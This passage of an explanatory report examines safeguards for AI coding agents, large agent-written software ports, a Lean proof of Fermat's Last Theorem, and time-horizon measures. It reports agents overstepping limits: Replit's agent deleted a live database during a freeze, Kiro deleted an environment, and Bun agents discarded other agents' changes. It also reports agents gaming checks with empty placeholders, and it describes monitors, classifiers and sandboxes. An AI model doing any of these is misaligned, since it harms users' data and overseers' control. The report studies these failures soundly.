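| Human sign-off | Lemkin could have refused the deletion if the system had waited for his answer | A second engineer might have questioned the deletion |
| Review by another AI | A reviewer could have compared the command with the freeze | A reviewer could have flagged the deletion |
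| Narrower permissions | The agent could not have reached the live data | Kiro could not have deleted the environment |
| Staged release | Little help, because the app had one database | The outage was already limited to one region |
| Easy reversal | Lemkin recovered the data | A faster way to restore the service would have shortened the outage |

The evidence for human sign-off is weakest when it is used as a routine check on everything. Reviewers approve more as they get used to agents, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped few dangerous commands. Eric Brandwine, a security vice-president at Amazon, argues that human approval is not the gold standard because people soon stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. His argument is consistent with Amazon's new rule on peer review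 if engineers need production access rarely enough for reviewers to think carefully about each request.

GitLab recommends that a named person remain accountable for every workflow that uses AI. This makes clear who has to fix a problem and gives that person a reason to ask for better safeguards, but it does not make a tired reviewer more likely to see a fault.

AI review is already common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71 percent of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but that AI tools were the only reviewers for 58 percent of those. A person therefore took part in reviewing only about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests. AI tools were also the only reviewers for 53 percent of reviewed pull requests written by people.

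It is less clear how well these tools find serious faults. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that developers merged 45.2 percent of pull requests that had comments only from AI reviewers, compared with 68.4 percent of those with comments only from people. This gap is weak evidence about the quality of AI review, because AI reviewers in the study could comment without deciding whether to merge, and a pull request that no person has looked at may be one that nobody wants. More worryingly, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues cite research in which automated reviews of agents' code focused more on style than on deeper problems.

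An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of faults as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose 5 percent of the agent's changes contain a serious fault, and the reviewer misses a fifth of such faults in tests. If it does equally well on the agent's code, 1 percent of changes will pass review with a serious fault. If it misses three-fifths of the agent's faults, 3 percent will. A company should therefore test the reviewer on faults from its own agents rather than rely on a general score.

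Narrower permissions are the safeguard most clearly relevant to both incidents, because they would have made the deletions impossible. AWS's security blog distinguishes controls that give the same result every time from those that do not. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it however often it tries, whereas a person or an AI reviewer might let one request through. However, the evidence comes from explanations of particular failures, not from a trial that also measured how much useful work the limits prevented. Someone also has to set the permissions correctly, and Amazon said this was what had gone wrong.

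Staged release limits the damage from faults that get past the other checks. Suppose a new version has a fault that would block 10,000 orders an hour if every customer had it. A company that releases the version to everyone and reverses the release after half an hour loses 5,000 orders. If it releases the version to 1 percent of customers first, it loses only 100 orders even if it takes an hour to notice the fault. Amazon's internal documents indirectly support this approach, since they attribute some of the shopping site's failures to updates that spread widely without suitable safeguards.

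Easy reversal worked for Lemkin, but changes to data are harder to undo than changes to code. Amazon's documents describe corrupted data that took hours to repair. Replit's data recovery guide says that restoring a backup replaces the current data, and that users need Replit's support staff to recover what was replaced. Anything customers entered after the backup could disappear from the app, at least temporarily. Reversal also cannot retrieve customer data that an agent has already sent outside the company.

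## Large programs written by agents with little human review

A reviewer can usually read all of an ordinary pull request, but in 2026 agents began writing programs far too long to review this way. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about a working year to read a million lines, and agents could write that many in days. The engineers in charge relied mostly on tests, comparisons with older programs and reviews by other agents. These methods worked best when the new program had to do exactly what an old one already did.

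### Four projects

| Project | Lines of code | Time | AI bill | People in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's C Compiler | 100,000 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher |
| FastRender, a web browser | Over 1 million | About a week | Not published | One lead engineer |
| Bun, moved from Zig to Rust | About 780,000 | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer |
| GitHub Copilot's agent software, moved to Rust | Over 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | One engineer, backed by a team |

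A compiler turns code that people write into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote one for C. Carlini set the goal, which included compiling the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and decided a few points of the design. The agents ran in a loop inside isolated containers, with permission prompts off, and each took a new task as soon as it finished the last. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and on presenting their results in a form the agents could use.

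FastRender is a browser from Cursor, the company behind the code editor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents wrote it at the same time, while people worked on the agents' prompts and division of labour. Cursor described the browser as built from scratch, but *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) notes that it used code from Mozilla's Servo browser engine and other existing libraries. The project took a few weeks, and the longest continuous run lasted about one week.

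Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, in which developers had to free memory by hand, and they made mistakes that caused leaks and crashes. The Rust compiler would have rejected the code containing those mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he had agents translate Bun into Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He spent about three hours agreeing translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files before starting the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for faults and another corrected them. When Sumner saw a recurring mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. He also read much of the Rust code next to the original and decided when to merge it.

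GitHub kept more people involved. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company moved the Copilot runtime to Rust in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions during the move. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which would take over 12 hours to read at 500 lines an hour. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), on GitHub's blog, that the company could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

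The three published bills work out to 15 to 21 cents per line. They cover only the AI, not the pay of the people who wrote the tests and reviewed the changes. For a similar reason, Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions headlines that credited GitHub's rewrite to one engineer and $120,000.

### Tests in place of a supervisor

Carlini thought the tests for his compiler had to be nearly perfect, because agents working without supervision would otherwise solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing test suites and added tests whenever he saw a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

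Agents can also pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, some agents replaced broken functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The Linux kernel was harder to test because it is one huge program that either starts or doesn't. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established compiler, as a reference:

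1. Compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. Try to run the kernel. If it works, the fault is not in that selection, so choose another.
3. If it fails, recompile some of the suspect files with GCC and try again.
4. Repeat until only a few suspect files are left.

If a single file is at fault and each attempt halves the number of files it could be, finding it among n files takes about log₂(n) attempts, or about ten for 1,000 files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and these took more work to find.

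A company could use the same idea to move the calendar program from the earlier sections to a faster language. It would give the old and new versions the same million appointments, compare the reminder times and investigate every difference. Nobody would have to write down the right answers, because the old program supplies them, even for odd cases its developers never documented.

This is why the method suits a port, which moves an existing program to another language, better than a new product. If the company adds shared calendars, the old version has no output to compare. The method also preserves old mistakes. If both versions send reminders an hour late after the clocks change, the comparison doesn't detect the error.

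Rare faults can escape even a large comparison. If a fault affects a fraction q of cases, the chance that N random cases all miss it is

(1 − q)^N

Running 100,000 test cases will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one case in 10,000, but has a 90 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one in a million. These estimates hold only if the test cases resemble real use.

Bun had an unusually good set of tests. Its developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. The 60,624 tests on Linux made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the port only after all the tests had passed on every platform, and confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

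The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Another fault appeared in the released version but not in the versions developers use for testing, because Rust leaves certain checks, and any work the code does inside them, out of released programs.

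### Fermat's Last Theorem: checking every step

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It is 13 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof.

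Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the theorem's one-line statement and no other Lean code, though they occasionally told the agents what to work on next. Another program confirmed that the line matched the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. A mathematician can therefore trust the result after reading that one line, as long as Lean works properly.

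That condition matters because a bug in Lean made a bogus proof of the same theorem appear to pass, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Anthropic's proof had also passed two independent checkers, so it did not rely on a single program.

In November 2026, Martin and colleagues reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. The agents used a third as much AI output as the first proof had taken, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate results to aim for and 47 smaller results from the first proof, so the comparison does not show how they would have done on a new problem.

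Lean checks the proof but not what the agents do while writing it. Martin and colleagues therefore kept each agent in a sandbox without internet access, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it took effect, and had a monitor review the agents' actions afterwards. These controls were stricter than Claude Code's auto mode, which lets an agent edit most project files unchecked.

Few programs have a goal that can be stated in one line. A full description of what a browser should do would be long enough to contain mistakes. Software can prove that a program follows its specification, but people still have to decide what the specification should require.

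### Dividing the work among many agents

Agents that share a project can repeat or undo each other's work. Carlini's agents claimed tasks by writing a small file for each one, which worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. When they moved on to the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Comparing random selections of files with GCC solved this too, because it gave each agent different faults to fix.

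Cursor also began by letting equal agents claim tasks, using a shared file with locks so that only one agent could change it at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed while holding it, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents still chose small, safe changes over hard problems. Cursor then gave them different roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also tried adding an agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it slowed the others down.

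Two minutes into the main stage of the Bun port, one agent used a command that sets aside all unsaved changes, including those of other agents, and another agent used a command that discards them. Sumner banned both commands and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. Instructions were not enough to control tests that could use up the computer's memory, so he had the operating system enforce limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

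In Anthropic's early attempts to prove Fermat's theorem, agents lost track of what the others had done. The company then adopted Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory that helped build it, describes a shared tree that links each statement to the smaller ones needed to prove it. An agent could look up which statements were ready to work on. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Lean would have rejected any proof of a false statement, but the agents could have wasted days looking for one.

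In the November run, the 1,000 agents had only a general-purpose database and had to organise themselves. A Russian account, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how. One agent led the other 999 and set up tables for plans, notes and tasks in the first ten minutes. After 27 minutes it postponed 47 statements that its helpers considered too hard and moved almost everyone to ten easier ones. Near the end, about 750 agents worked on the hardest remaining statement, which one agent had earlier estimated had less than a 1 percent chance of being finished. They split it into 2,418 smaller tasks and finished it 18 minutes before the whole proof was complete.

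### What a time horizon measures

METR, which ran the productivity trials described earlier, also estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. It measures how long skilled people take to do each task and how often a model succeeds at it. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A simple version of the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

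where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

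A model with a 27-hour horizon may still be unreliable at a day's work. If β is 1, for example, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person under seven hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take about 16 minutes. The real curve may be flatter or steeper. A few hundred test tasks are also too few to measure failures that happen once in 10,000 attempts.

An agent with a 50 percent success rate is more useful when a test can detect its failures, because it can then try again. Five independent attempts would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time, though real attempts often fail for the same reason. Without a test, nobody would know which half of the finished tasks were wrong.

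Checks and retries help explain how agents completed projects much longer than their time horizons. Sumner thought the Bun port would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. That is more than 200 times METR's longest time-horizon estimate, but the agents worked on one file or one failing test at a time.

The success rate also does not measure how much damage a failure does. A wrong translation that fails a test wastes a few minutes, but an agent working on a live database might delete it, as Replit's agent did. Two deployed systems with the same time horizon could therefore need very different amounts of oversight.

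### Can anyone maintain the code?

Code that passes its tests may still be hard to change. Software Improvement Group's *Agentic AI in software engineering works best with a human* (2026) compares FastRender and Claude's C Compiler with OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant whose human maintainers decide its structure and which changes to merge. The firm scores programs from one to five stars by analyzing their code.

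| Program | Maintainability | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| FastRender | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenClaw | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The firm wants new systems to score four for maintainability, and says that changes to programs scoring below two tend to be slow, risky and expensive. It attributes OpenClaw's higher scores to human involvement, but three programs are too few to establish that. A browser and a compiler are harder to write than an assistant that connects existing services. The makers of the browser and compiler were also testing how much agents could do, while OpenClaw's maintainers were building something for people to use. The firm sells code analysis and ends its article by recommending its own product.

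The scores are also less precise than they look. FastRender's maintainability score fell from 1.3 to 1.1 after the firm improved its analysis of large Rust programs. The firm did not run the programs' full test suites or check their security. OpenClaw had the best structure of the three, but it had a flaw that let malicious websites take control of the assistant.

Other evidence suggests that the two experimental programs are poorly structured. Buntz reports that Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, called FastRender's code "a tangle of spaghetti". Carlini judged his compiler's code reasonable but well below an expert's standard. He tried hard to fix its remaining limitations, but new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked. These failures are more direct evidence than a star rating because they show that the code was hard for agents to change, as well as for people.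 Lin, however, found that new agents could still understand FastRender and make progress.

Code Simplicity's *Does code quality even matter anymore?* disputes some developers' view that such problems will matter less once AI does the maintenance. It argues that AI models also make more mistakes in code that is hard to understand, and that each confusing change makes the next one harder. If every change added 1 percent to the effort of the next, the effort would nearly triple after 100 changes. Better models could slow this growth, or rewrite the worst parts if someone asked them to. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed with Claude's compiler but, according to Willison (2026), concluded that automating the writing of code makes design and long-term care more important.

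A port avoids part of this problem because it can keep a structure that people designed. Sumner had the agents follow the old code closely, and he says anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. But this approach also keeps some of the old risks. About 4 percent of the new code is in blocks where Rust's compiler cannot guarantee that the program uses memory safely, and Sumner's team plans to reduce that share gradually.

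### How the programs have fared

Companies have put both ports into use. Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and its typical startup time on Linux fell by about 10 percent. Willison checked an installed copy in July and found the names of 563 Rust files inside it. Anthropic owns both Claude Code and Bun, so it had an interest in adopting the port. But Prisma, an outside company, also launched a public test of a hosting service on it. Prisma's engineers had run into memory leaks and connections that failed to recover, and they found that the new version fixed both.

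By July, Sumner's team had found 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed, compared with the 19 faults the port introduced. In one test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Some of the improvement came from later work on the Rust code rather than from the translation. The count of 19 includes only faults found in the first two months.

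Bun's rewrite probably benefited from finishing quickly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites used to overrun because developers kept adding features to the old program, which the new one then had to copy. A rewrite planned for nine months could take more than two years. Bun's agents finished before the old version had changed much. GitHub instead replaced its software piece by piece and kept releasing it.

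The compiler and the browser have no comparable record. Claude's C Compiler can build Linux and many other programs, but the code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's with all optimisations turned off. It also uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. FastRender could display Wikipedia and CNN, but showed black boxes in place of some images. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor offered its program as a replacement for existing ones.
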